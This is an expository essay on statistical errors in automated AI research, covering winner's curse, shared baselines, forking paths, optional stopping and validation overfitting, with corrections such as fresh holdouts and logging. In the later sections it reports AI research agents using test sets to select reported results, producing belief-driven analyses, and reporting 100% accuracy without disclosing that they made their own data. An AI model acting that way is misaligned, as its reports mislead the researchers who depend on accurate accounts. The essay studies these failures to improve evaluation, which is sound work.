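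Repeated attempts raise the rate further. Zanolini and Le use the term luck-fishing for resubmitting a useless contest entry until a noisy check accepts it. Automated researchers can do the same by accident if several agents have the same idea or one agent tries slight variations of it. Ten independent attempts at a useless change, each with a 5% chance of passing, produce at least one apparent success 40% of the time. Ten attempts also raise a real improvement's chance of passing at least once from 17% to 85%. The useless change's chance grows eightfold and the real one's fivefold, so a larger share of the accepted changes are false unless the agents record failed attempts and take them into account when judging a success.

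Some direct evidence suggests that false wins outnumber real ones in practice. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared the conclusions that AI research agents drew from their experiments with the real results. On a speedrun task, where the aim is to train a language model as fast as possible, agents concluded that a change had "improved" the model several times more often than one really had. This happened because, as in the running example, rerunning the same configuration moved the loss by more than most of the agents' changes did.

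### When everyone shares one baseline

The running example gives every idea its own baseline runs. In practice, researchers usually measure the baseline once and compare every candidate with that score, because otherwise half the budget would be spent on retraining the same program. If that one baseline run is unlucky, every candidate looks better than it is.

The number of apparent improvements can depend on which baseline run is used. In the 2026 transformer study, Zhao and colleagues compared 19 modified models with the average of three baseline runs, which scored 0.4815, 0.4820 and 0.4853. If they had run the baseline only once and kept the same margin of two standard deviations, seven of the same 19 models would have counted as improvements with either of the two lower-scoring runs, but only two with the highest-scoring run.

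They ran the baseline only once at 3 billion parameters. All seven promising modifications that finished training there beat it, by 0.0093 to 0.0169. The seven comparisons share that one baseline score, so a single unlucky baseline run could have made all seven look better than they were. The smallest gain is about 4.5 times the σ measured on the smaller model, so luck is an unlikely explanation unless the larger model's scores are much noisier.

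When each candidate and the shared baseline have the same number of runs, the errors in any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. Each comparison's error is the candidate's error minus the baseline's. These two errors have equal variance, and the baseline's error is the same in every comparison, so half the variance is shared.

If each of the 7,600 useless ideas has its own baseline run, 380 of them pass, give or take about 20. If all 8,000 ideas are instead compared with one baseline run, and the acceptance threshold stays at 2.33σ, the false-acceptance rate for a single comparison is still 5%, but the total number of false acceptances becomes far less predictable.

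| The one baseline run scores | Real wins | False wins | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ above its long-run average | 4 | 3 | 46% |
| exactly its long-run average | 37 | 76 | 67% |
| σ below its long-run average | 149 | 702 | 83% |

Over many searches the false wins would still average 380, but one search might produce a handful and another several hundred. The laboratory can't tell from the results whether a long list of improvements means that the agents found unusually many real ones or that the baseline happened to score low in one run. The problem is harder to notice when agents share their findings, because a dozen successes look like independent confirmation even though they all rest on the same low baseline score.

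Sharing a baseline is still efficient if the laboratory measures it well. With k runs for each candidate and k₀ for the baseline, the standard error of each measured improvement is σ√(1/k + 1/k₀). For m candidates and a fixed total number of runs, this error is smallest when the baseline gets √m times as many runs as each candidate. With 16,000 runs and 1,000 candidates, that means about 500 runs of the baseline and 15 of each candidate. The standard error is then 0.26σ, compared with 0.5σ when each candidate gets eight runs and its own eight baseline runs.

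Each time an agent's change becomes the new incumbent, the old baseline measurements no longer apply. Measuring 20 successive incumbents with 500 runs each would use 10,000 of the 16,000 runs. Automated loops tend instead to keep the score that the winning change got when it won, which takes much less compute. Zanolini and Le describe a public contest, with $20,000 in prizes for speeding up a defence against quantum attacks, in which the organisers run each entry once and compare it with the stored score of the current best. A stored winning score is more likely to be a lucky one, which makes the next real improvement harder to recognise.

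## Why does the best result look better than it is?

The winner's curse happens because a high measurement is more likely to contain a lucky error than an unlucky one. It affects both useless changes and real improvements, and its size is easy to calculate if the noise follows a bell curve.

### The largest of many results

Suppose a laboratory tests N changes, none of which has any effect. The measured gains, in standard errors, are N independent draws from a standard bell curve. If Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x, then all N fall below x with probability Φ(x)^N. For x = 3.2, Φ(x) is 0.99931, and its thousandth power is about 0.5. So about half the time, the best of 1,000 useless changes will appear to beat the baseline by more than 3.2 standard errors.

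The table gives the average size of the largest gain and converts it to units of σ for the two plans in the running example.

| Useless changes tested | Expected largest gain, in standard errors | With eight runs per side | With one run per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8σ | 2.2σ |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3σ | 3.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6σ | 4.6σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9σ | 5.4σ |

The largest gain grows slowly with the number of attempts, so under a fixed budget most of the exaggeration comes from noisier comparisons. The eight-run plan tests 950 useless ideas, and on average the luckiest shows a gain of 1.6σ. The one-run plan tests 7,600, and the luckiest shows 5.4σ. Testing eight times as many useless ideas raises the expected maximum only from 3.2 to 3.8 standard errors, but each standard error is 2.8 times as large.

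Some of the tested changes are real improvements. With eight runs per side, the change with the highest measured gain is a real improvement about 96% of the time, and its measured gain averages about 2.1σ, twice the true value. With one run per side, the change with the highest measured gain is useless about 60% of the time, and its measured gain averages about 5.6σ, even though no change in the example has a true gain above σ.

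Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. A manager who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives the average disappointment for three options whose estimates each have a standard deviation of one. It is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases because of a simulation error, which made the curse seem to fade much faster as the options move apart.

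Overstating the winner's gain is a different mistake from picking the wrong winner. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls the loss from picking the wrong one *regret*, which is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. In the one-run plan, the top change has a true gain of about 0.4σ on average, so the regret is 0.6σ and the overstatement is about 5.2σ. In the eight-run plan, the laboratory chooses well, with a regret of only 0.04σ, but it still overstates its gain by about 1.2σ.

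### Real improvements that must pass a threshold

Most laboratories keep every change that passes a test, and a threshold exaggerates gains too. Suppose a change has true gain δ, the comparison has standard error s, and the laboratory accepts measured gains above c. The average measured gain among accepted results is

δ + s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (c − δ)/s

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The fraction is the average error, in standard errors, among results lucky enough to pass.

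In the one-run plan, δ is σ, s is 1.41σ and c is 2.33σ, so z is 0.94 and the fraction is about 1.48. Real improvements that pass have an average measured gain of σ + 1.41σ × 1.48, or about 3.1σ. With eight runs per side, the same calculation gives about 1.3σ.

| Required gain | Eight runs: real improvement | Eight runs: useless change | One run: real improvement | One run: useless change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
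| Any gain | 1.0σ | 0.4σ | 1.6σ | 1.1σ |
| 1.645 standard errors | 1.3σ | 1.0σ | 3.1σ | 2.9σ |
| 3 standard errors | 1.8σ | 1.6σ | 4.7σ | 4.6σ |

(Each entry is the average measured gain of changes that pass. The true gains are σ and zero.)

A stricter threshold exaggerates the surviving gains more. In the one-run plan, accepted real improvements show an average gain of 3.1σ and accepted useless changes show 2.9σ, so the size of a recorded gain is little help in telling them apart.

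Errors in individual gains add up when a laboratory forecasts its overall progress. If the gains were additive, the 450 changes accepted under the one-run plan would have a total recorded gain of about 1,320σ but a true gain of 70σ. Under the eight-run plan, the recorded total would be about 90σ and the true total 32σ.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average factor by which a significant result overstates the true effect the *exaggeration ratio*. In the running example it is 3.1 with one run per side and 1.3 with eight. The ratio depends mainly on power. For the 5% one-sided test used here, it is only about 1.14 at 80% power. In one of Gelman and Carlin's examples, with about 6% power, the ratio was 9.7 and a significant estimate had a 24% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

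They recommend calculating the ratio before running a study and say the hardest part is finding a plausible effect size from outside information. An automated laboratory has the same difficulty. If it takes the effect size from its own past wins, which selection has already inflated, it overestimates its power and underestimates the exaggeration.

### What happened when researchers checked the winners

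The calculations so far treat an idea and its code as the same thing. But an agent makes many small choices when it implements an idea, and another agent would make different ones. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a winning program's gain comes from the idea. They collected 3,048 attempts by AI agents to implement written ideas on 31 tasks, each of which involved classifying the rows of a data table.

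Their main experiment covered 18 of the tasks, with four ideas per task. Agents wrote five programs for each idea, and the researchers picked the idea with the highest average score and then its best program. They compared that program with 12 new programs that fresh agent sessions wrote from the same description. They used one part of the data for selection and another for the final comparison. They did this for two kinds of agent, one limited to a few model calls and one that could read and edit files more freely.

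The selected programs beat the baseline by 0.48 accuracy points with the limited agent and 0.80 points with the freer one. New implementations of the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35 points. The selected programs therefore outscored the new implementations by 0.38 points with the limited agent (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 points with the freer one (0.05 to 1.12). All these figures include penalties for programs that crashed or departed from the idea.

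The premium is real if the laboratory keeps the winning code, because that code scored higher on data that played no part in choosing it. But if the laboratory concludes that the idea is worth 0.48 points and asks another agent to build it into a different program, it overestimates the idea. The total drop from the scores used for selection to those of a fresh implementation was larger still, at 0.61 and 1.12 points. Part of the extra drop could come from the change in data and training-set size.

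A few tasks produced most of the premium. The median task had a premium of about 0.03 points with the limited agent and 0.02 with the freer one. Removing the most influential task lowered the averages to 0.20 and 0.14. When Ning and colleagues kept only programs that a language model judged faithful to the idea, the freer agent's premium was 0.33, but removing one task lowered it to 0.01. The evidence is therefore stronger for a positive average premium across these tasks than for a premium on a typical task.

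The comparison of selected and new code was a secondary test, though the researchers specified it before they saw the final results. In their four primary tests, they checked whether the way of combining several programs' scores affected how good the chosen idea was. They found no clear difference, with p-values of at least 0.56 after correction for multiple tests. Averaging five programs per idea, for example, did not clearly lead to better choices than using one. Many tasks could not have revealed a difference, because every rule chose equally well on them. All the tasks were small and the main experiment used one family of models, so the premium could be larger or smaller in language-model training.

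In these experiments, accuracy depended more on the program than on the seed. Between 69% and 83% of the complete programs had the same accuracy with all three seeds, while the accuracy of different faithful programs for the same idea had a standard deviation of about one point. How a laboratory should divide its runs between new implementations and new seeds depends on how much accuracy varies with each and how much compute each takes.

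In a second study, *Auto-FL-Research* (Roth, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent searched for better ways to do federated learning, in which hospitals or other organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The agent tried up to 100 candidates on each of 11 tasks. The researchers then reran each winner and its baseline with five seeds. The gains held up on nine tasks, in many cases because they were far larger than the noise.

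On a breast cancer task, the best candidate in the search scored 0.843 but averaged 0.808 over repeat runs, almost exactly the baseline's 0.807. On a task with celebrity photographs, the winner averaged slightly below the baseline. In an extra search on a tissue-slide classification task, the candidate with the highest single-seed score, 0.834, averaged 0.738. Another candidate averaged 0.794, so picking the highest single score would have overstated performance and selected a worse candidate.

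The agent saw the evaluation scores throughout its search, so its winners may have suited those particular examples, and repeat runs cannot reveal this. Roth and colleagues checked for it on two tasks by selecting a candidate on one part of the evaluation data and scoring it on the rest. On a handwriting task, the selected candidate kept a gain of 0.030. On a heart disease task, the selected candidate turned out to be a false positive, even though the main search's winner had kept a gain of 0.074 across five seeds.

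The third case illustrates the formula for the maximum. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, Nguyen (2026) describes three attempts to improve a small coding agent that fixes software bugs. In each attempt, several variants and the unchanged agent ran twice on the same 48 tasks, and the leading variant then had a larger test on new tasks. In the first attempt, all five variants beat the unchanged agent, and the best led by 6.2 percentage points.

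Nguyen later calculated the lead to expect if no variant differed from the unchanged agent. The noise in one variant's score had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the largest of five draws from a bell curve averages 1.16 standard deviations. The best of five identical variants would therefore lead by about 2.4 points on average, and the best of two by 1.2. The unchanged agent had also scored lower in that session than in either of the other two sessions, which raised all five leads.

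| Attempt | Variants | Lead on the first tasks | Expected lead if all were equal | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.2 points | 2.4 points | −0.35 points |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 points | 1.2 points | −0.39 points |
| 3 | 2 | 5.2 points | 1.2 points | +4.10 points |

Subtracting the expected lead would have left the first variant with an apparent gain of 3.8 points, but it showed no gain on new tasks. This subtraction corrects the average over many searches, but a single winner may have been much luckier or less lucky than average. The third variant kept most of its lead, though it narrowly missed the significance threshold Nguyen had set in advance.

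### Correcting the estimate

The most direct remedy is to run the winner again and estimate its gain from the new runs alone. The luck that helped it win has no effect on the new runs, so their average is unbiased. With a fixed budget, however, these runs leave fewer for choosing changes. If the eight-run plan used four runs per side to choose changes and four to measure them, its power would fall from 64% to 41%, and it would find about 20 of the 50 real improvements instead of 32. The standard error of the estimated gains would also rise from 0.5σ to 0.71σ.

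Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, add that discarding the first batch of runs wastes information, because those runs can still help estimate the winner's effect once the analysis allows for selection. Cross-fitting recovers some of that information. The researcher uses one half of the data to choose a winner and the other half to estimate its effect, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. But the halves can pick different winners, in which case the average does not describe any single change.

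Fresh runs also give a biased estimate if the laboratory uses them to select a winner again. Suppose it retests all 450 accepted changes from the one-run plan with eight new runs per side and announces the highest result. The luckiest of the 380 useless changes will again show a gain of about 1.5σ. Fresh runs give an unbiased estimate only if the laboratory chooses the winner before running them and scores it on fresh test data.

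*Shrinkage* needs no extra runs. It pulls every measured gain towards the average gain of all the ideas tested, and it pulls harder when the measurements are noisier. In the version that Berman and colleagues tested, the corrected gain is

a × (measured gain) + (1 − a) × (average gain), with a = τ²/(τ² + s²)

where τ² is the variance of the true gains across ideas and s² is the variance of the measurement error. If the noise is much larger than the real differences between ideas, a is close to zero and the method treats nearly all of a high score as luck.

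In the running example, the true gains average 0.05σ and have a variance of 0.0475σ², so a is 0.16 for the eight-run plan and 0.023 for the one-run plan. Because the example fixes how many ideas help and by how much, we can also calculate the best estimate of each change's true gain and compare it with the shrunken estimate.

| Plan | Measured gain | Best estimate of the true gain | Shrunken estimate |
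|---|---|---|---|
| One run per side | 3.1σ | 0.16σ | 0.12σ |
| One run per side | 5.6σ | 0.40σ | 0.18σ |
| Eight runs per side | 1.3σ | 0.56σ | 0.25σ |
| Eight runs per side | 2.1σ | 0.97σ | 0.38σ |

Shrinkage removes the absurd claims, but it lowers the best results of the eight-run plan too much. The formula assumes that true gains follow a bell curve, whereas in this example most ideas do nothing and a few have a true gain of a full σ. Andrews and colleagues point out that this kind of shrinkage corrects the winner's curse only when the assumed distribution of true effects is right. In simulations based on data about which American neighbourhoods help children to prosper, it reduced the bias in the estimates for the top neighbourhoods but did not eliminate it.

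The method also needs a good estimate of τ², the spread of the true gains. With one run per side, the variance of the measured gains is about 2.05σ², of which 2σ² is noise. An error of little more than 1% in σ would therefore reduce the estimate of τ² to zero or double it. A laboratory that estimated σ from 20 baseline runs could easily be wrong by 20%. The eight-run plan avoids this problem because its repeated runs of 1,000 candidates and baselines give a precise estimate of σ.

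Shrinkage usually does not change which candidate wins, and it preserves the order of the candidates when all the comparisons are equally noisy. When some candidates have noisier scores than others, it lowers those scores more, which counteracts the advantage that unstable training recipes have in a search for the highest score.

A third approach, *conditional inference*, uses the original runs but corrects for choosing the highest scorer. The ordinary 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the measurement, is valid for a change chosen in advance. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that it is not valid for a winner, because a winner's score is likely to be unusually high. If the candidates are equally good, the winner's interval contains its true value 78% of the time with ten candidates and 28% of the time with 50.

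Andrews and colleagues account for the fact that the winner's score must exceed the runner-up's, which means it follows a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's score removed. For any assumed true gain, a researcher can use this curve to calculate the chance of a score at least as high as the one observed. The corrected estimate is the gain for which that chance is one half, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

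The size of the correction depends on the gap to the runner-up. Suppose the winner's measured score is 4 standard errors above the baseline, and the winner and runner-up are equally noisy.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.97 |
| 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 3.9 | −2.8 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction. When the top two scores nearly tie, the corrected estimate can be far below zero and its interval extremely wide. Near ties are normal in a large search, so the method is least useful in the searches that need correction most. Among the 8,000 ideas in the one-run plan, the top two scores are on average only about a quarter of a standard error apart.

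A *projection interval* avoids this problem because it is wide enough to cover the true gains of all the candidates at once, whichever wins. It extends about 4.05 standard errors on each side of the estimate for 1,000 candidates, and about 4.5 for 8,000. A typical winner of the eight-run plan would get an interval from about 0.1σ to 4.2σ, enough to show that the change helps but not by how much. A typical winner of the one-run plan would get an interval from about −0.8σ to 12σ.

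Andrews and colleagues combine the two methods in a hybrid interval, which stays close to the conditional one when there is a clear winner and is limited in width when there is a near tie. In their examples with 10 and 50 options, it was typically shorter than the projection interval at every gap they tried. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid interval has a weaker guarantee. It contains the winner's true value 95% of the time on average over all the changes that might have won, but it can do so less often for a particular winner, such as a weak candidate that beat a much better one by luck. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid interval wider than necessary in their simulations.

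In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a controlled amount of randomness to the selection. They report that their method chooses almost as well as taking the top scores and gives shorter intervals than existing methods. They suggest it for uses such as model leaderboards.

In simulations by Berman and colleagues, most of which compared two options, the uncorrected score gave the most accurate estimate of the chosen option's value when one option was much better, and cross-fitting did when the two were nearly equal. For choosing an option, the uncorrected scores did best throughout. If the scores are equally noisy, a laboratory could reasonably rank its candidates by uncorrected score and correct only the gain it records for the winner.

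## What errors come from flexible choices rather than random noise?

The error rates so far assume that a laboratory decides how to judge a change before it sees any scores. If it chooses the metric, test set or stopping point after seeing scores, a useless change passes a test at the 5% level more than 5% of the time. Averaging more training runs does not fix this, because the laboratory can still make the same choices after seeing the averages.

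### One reported analysis, many possible ones

Statisticians use the term *forking paths* for the problem that arises when a researcher runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes this from "fishing", in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think forking paths are much more common than fishing, and a researcher may follow one without realizing it.

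"The Garden of Forking Paths" gives an invented example in which a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to score differently on a maths test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. An effect among men only would fit the theory, and so would an effect among women only. The researcher sees one of these patterns in the data, finds a sensible explanation and tests it. The p-value is then wrong, because it assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data showed.

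An automated researcher can do the same with benchmarks. Suppose a change has no effect, and an agent looks at its scores on five benchmarks. The change looks best on the reasoning questions, so the agent decides that the change is about reasoning and runs a single 5% test there. The test passes whenever any of the five would have passed, which happens 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of the time if the errors on the five benchmarks are independent. An agent that ran all five tests would have the same error rate, but a reader could correct for them because its log would show five tests instead of one.

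Gelman and Loken do not object to refining a hypothesis after seeing the data, and they do so in their own work. They also say the problem would be small if real effects were large and measurements precise, but the one-run plan involves small effects and imprecise measurements.

### Where an agent's path can fork

An agent that tests a change to a training recipe has at least five choices that its scores can influence.

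| Choice | How the scores can steer it |
|---|---|
| Metric | The agent reports accuracy because the loss did not improve |
| Benchmark subset | The agent drops the tests where the candidate did badly as unrepresentative |
| Checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) | The agent takes the candidate's best checkpoint and the baseline's last one |
| Baseline's hyperparameters | The agent tunes the candidate and leaves the baseline at its default settings |
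| Stopping point | The agent adds seeds until the gain looks significant |

Each choice can have a good reason behind it, and a reader of the final comparison can rarely tell whether the reason came before the score. These choices can still cause large errors. Suppose an agent tries a useless change with ten equally good settings, runs each once, and compares the best with a single baseline run. The best of ten scores averages 1.54σ above the mean, so the change beats the baseline by that much on average despite doing nothing. Its lead exceeds the 2.33σ threshold for a one-run comparison about 25% of the time, instead of 5%.

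### Adding seeds until the result is significant

An agent that adds seeds one at a time is often trying to save compute by stopping as soon as the evidence looks strong enough. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*. Suppose the agent runs the candidate and the baseline twice each and tests the difference. If the gain is not significant, it adds one run to each side and tests again, up to ten runs per side. Assume it knows σ, so the significance threshold is always 1.645 standard errors.

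Each check on its own passes a useless change 5% of the time. The checks share most of their runs, so the total error rate is lower than the sum of their individual rates. About half of the useless changes that would pass at three runs have already passed at two, so the check at three runs adds 2.4 percentage points instead of 5. Later checks add less, but the total keeps growing.

| Last check, in runs per side | Useless changes accepted by then |
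|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 7 | 13% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 9 | 14% |
| 10 | 15% |

In the running example, a budget of 16,000 runs is enough to test 800 ideas with ten runs per side, and 40 of those ideas are real improvements. If the laboratory tests each idea once, after all its runs finish, it accepts 38 useless changes and 29 real improvements, so 57% of its wins are false. If its agents check for a win after every run, they accept about 114 useless changes. Even if they also accepted all 40 real improvements, 74% of the wins would be false.

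Medical statisticians worked this out decades ago, because doctors want to stop a trial early if a treatment clearly works. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts that McPherson found an error rate of nearly 20% after ten unadjusted tests. This is higher than the 15% here mainly because he counted apparent harm as well as apparent benefit and started testing with the first batch. He also showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten tests would keep the overall rate at 5%.

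The winner's curse remains even with a corrected significance threshold. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, reports a simulation in which the true effect was 0.35 but the estimated effect averaged 0.53 in trials that reached significance.

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes the usual account, arguing that each individual test keeps its 5% error rate and that the higher rate belongs to a claim about the whole series of tests. That is a fair point about a scientist who interprets each test separately, but the higher rate applies to an automated loop that keeps a change if any check passes, because the loop's decision depends on the whole series. Some tests stay valid under continuous monitoring. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), they gave false positives about 2% of the time, compared with 37.6%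 for 100 unadjusted looks.

### How far do agents disagree about the same data?

Human analysts often reach different answers from the same data set. In one study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Studies like this take months to organise, but agents can now repeat them in hours.

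Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each agent received a short paragraph stating a belief, such as a favourable or unfavourable view of immigration, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agent then fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Twenty agents received each belief on each question, producing 160 reports.

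On all four questions, agents with opposite beliefs reported systematically different results. On immigration, the gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection to welfare attitudes, the gap shrank but did not vanish, and the agents still found effects in the direction they had been told to believe.

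Miao and colleagues used the logs to trace the source of the gap. Both camps got nearly identical results in the first round, and the gap widened as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next. When two agents saw almost the same negative estimate, one took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. The gap widened further when the agents chose which model to report.

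A separate AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of these reports, and a majority of three human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. To see how widely acceptable answers could vary, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 reviewed models for the immigration question. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect. The central 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single model. On this question, the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than the sampling of the data did.

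Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger experiment, with 4,946 runs across three data sets, four language models and five sets of instructions. They fixed in advance the quantity each agent had to estimate. The instructions ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for supporting results. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed between these two extremes by 34 percentage points on a question about television news and by 66 points on one about AI-assisted programming.

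The two studies differ on how much a mere belief matters. Miao and colleagues found that stating a belief was enough to split the agents, while Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and those told that it was not. The designs may explain this, because Miao and colleagues made every agent fit 100 models and pick one, which gave a small leaning many chances to affect the result. An automated researcher that tests hundreds of changes is closer to that design, although it usually trains models instead of analysing surveys.

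Bertran and colleagues also used a language model to audit each run's full transcript, and 67% of the runs passed. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones. The audit narrowed the differences in conclusions but did not remove them.

### What do AI-scientist systems choose to report?

No one told the agents in the next experiment to favour an answer. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan a research project, run the experiments and write a paper. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data.

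Luo and colleagues tested whether automated research systems select results using the test set. They took five finished candidates from a project, ranked them by their training and validation scores, and then reversed the test scores so that the best candidate had the worst one. The reversal should not affect which candidate is chosen, because the test set should play no part in the choice. Agent Laboratory picked the best candidate in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2 did so in 82% of trials before and 31.5% after, and it picked the worst candidate in 49% of trials after the reversal, up from none. Both systems therefore used the test set to select what to report, so the winning test score would overstate how well the method works on new data.

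The results for the other choices were less consistent. When The AI Scientist v2 could pick from 20 benchmarks, it chose from the easiest group 47% of the time if it could see the best published scores and 18% of the time if it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked a metric because it gave a better score, though the order of the metrics in the instructions affected the choice. An arbitrary choice like this, made before any results exist, makes results harder to compare but does not raise the false-positive rate.

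In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on data with deliberately wrong labels, which should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%. It had made its own data or used only part of the data provided, and its papers did not always mention this. These systems used models from 2025, so newer ones may behave better.

### Reusing one validation set

Agents usually score all their candidates on the same validation set. A score is an unbiased measure of a model only if the validation questions did not influence how the agent built it. That influence grows each time the agent keeps a candidate because it scored well.

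If an agent submits 100 sheets of random answers to a validation set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best sheet will score about 54%. But if the agent flips every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then combines all 100 sheets by majority vote, the combined sheet will score about 60% on those questions and 50% on any others. This inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, much faster than the best sheet's score.

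Two proposals from 2015 limit how much an agent can learn from each score. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues suggested one of them, the *reusable holdout*, in which a program controls the researcher's access to the held-out data. The program compares the model's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, so the researcher learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the researcher can no longer use the held-out data.

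Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for machine learning competitions. The leaderboard gives a competitor a new score only if the entry beats that competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most of the random answer sheets in the example would then get the old score, so the agent would not know which ones to flip.

The Ladder works less well if one competitor has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. By that calculation, 20 agents that each keep their own best score would need a validation set 20 times as large, while agents that share one incumbent and one score would count as a single account. The Ladder protects only against fitting the questions, so a change can still clear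 the margin because of a lucky seed.

Earlier work on research agents found that their results on hidden test data peaked early and then declined, and blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested this explanation on 30 Kaggle competitions. They first let agents choose their own data splits and report their own validation scores, and saw the same decline. They then set aside a fixed tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and another tenth to pick the final entry. The agents saw only their scores, never the labels.

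| Hours of search | Average rank with self-reported scores | Average rank with fixed, hidden evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43rd percentile | 60th percentile |
| 24 | 57th percentile | 72nd percentile |
| 72 | 56th percentile | 76th percentile |

With the fixed evaluation, results kept improving. The candidates that scored best on the search data did not do worse and worse on the test data, as they would have if the agents had been memorising the search data. Choosing the final entry by the untouched tenth instead made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation had caused the decline, because a candidate could win through a lucky data split or a bug in its own scoring code. Their method changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effects of lucky splits and faulty scoring. They also warn that true overfitting may appear as agents get more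 compute.

This kind of overfitting has already appeared on small validation sets. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from only 32 of them, checking its methods against results from six models. Over 34 attempts, the error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model that the agent never saw rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Results from only six models are easy to fit exactly and provide very little to learn from.

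*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports a case consistent with this, in which an agent searched for a formula to fit some data. Within eight minutes it found one that explained 96% of the variation in the development data and 59% in hidden data from outside the development data's range. Further optimisation on the development data led the agent away from the formula that generalised best.

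### A logged search with a final holdout

The simplest protection is to keep some data out of the search and use them only once. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapts Karpathy's loop to do this and to log every attempt, including failures.

Shin applied the method to forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The average of 23 professional forecasters' predictions is known to be hard to beat, and the agent looked for a better way to combine them. Shin ran three separate searches, totaling 661 experiments, on data that ended in 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches finished, then scored each winner on them once. The table gives the typical forecast error relative to that of the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

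| Search | Experiments | Error on the search data | Error on the later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three winners looked good on the search data. On the later data, one did worse than the simple average, and the best one's gain fell from 49% to 19%. The two that still beat the average may have done so partly by luck, since with only 36 quarters of later data, neither gain was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.13). Shin adds that a language model may have learned something about the later years in training, so keeping the data out of the agent's folder does not guarantee a clean test.

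The log also recorded how the searches drifted, which a reader could not learn from the final script alone. The agent's written instructions prohibited combining the chosen method with others but encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled. The second search, which produced the best result, gradually replaced the method it was supposed to tune.

A lab that trains models can copy the design by scoring each search's winner once, using new seeds and questions that no agent has used.

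Human researchers rarely record the analyses they tried and dropped, but an agent's log can hold all of them, which helps reviewers. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for faults in AI-written research, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, no better than guessing, and 74% with the logs and code as well. It also raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a tool that lists the decisions in a collection of agents' analyses, found gaps between what the agents wrote and what their code did, so logs should include the code as well as the agent's account of it.

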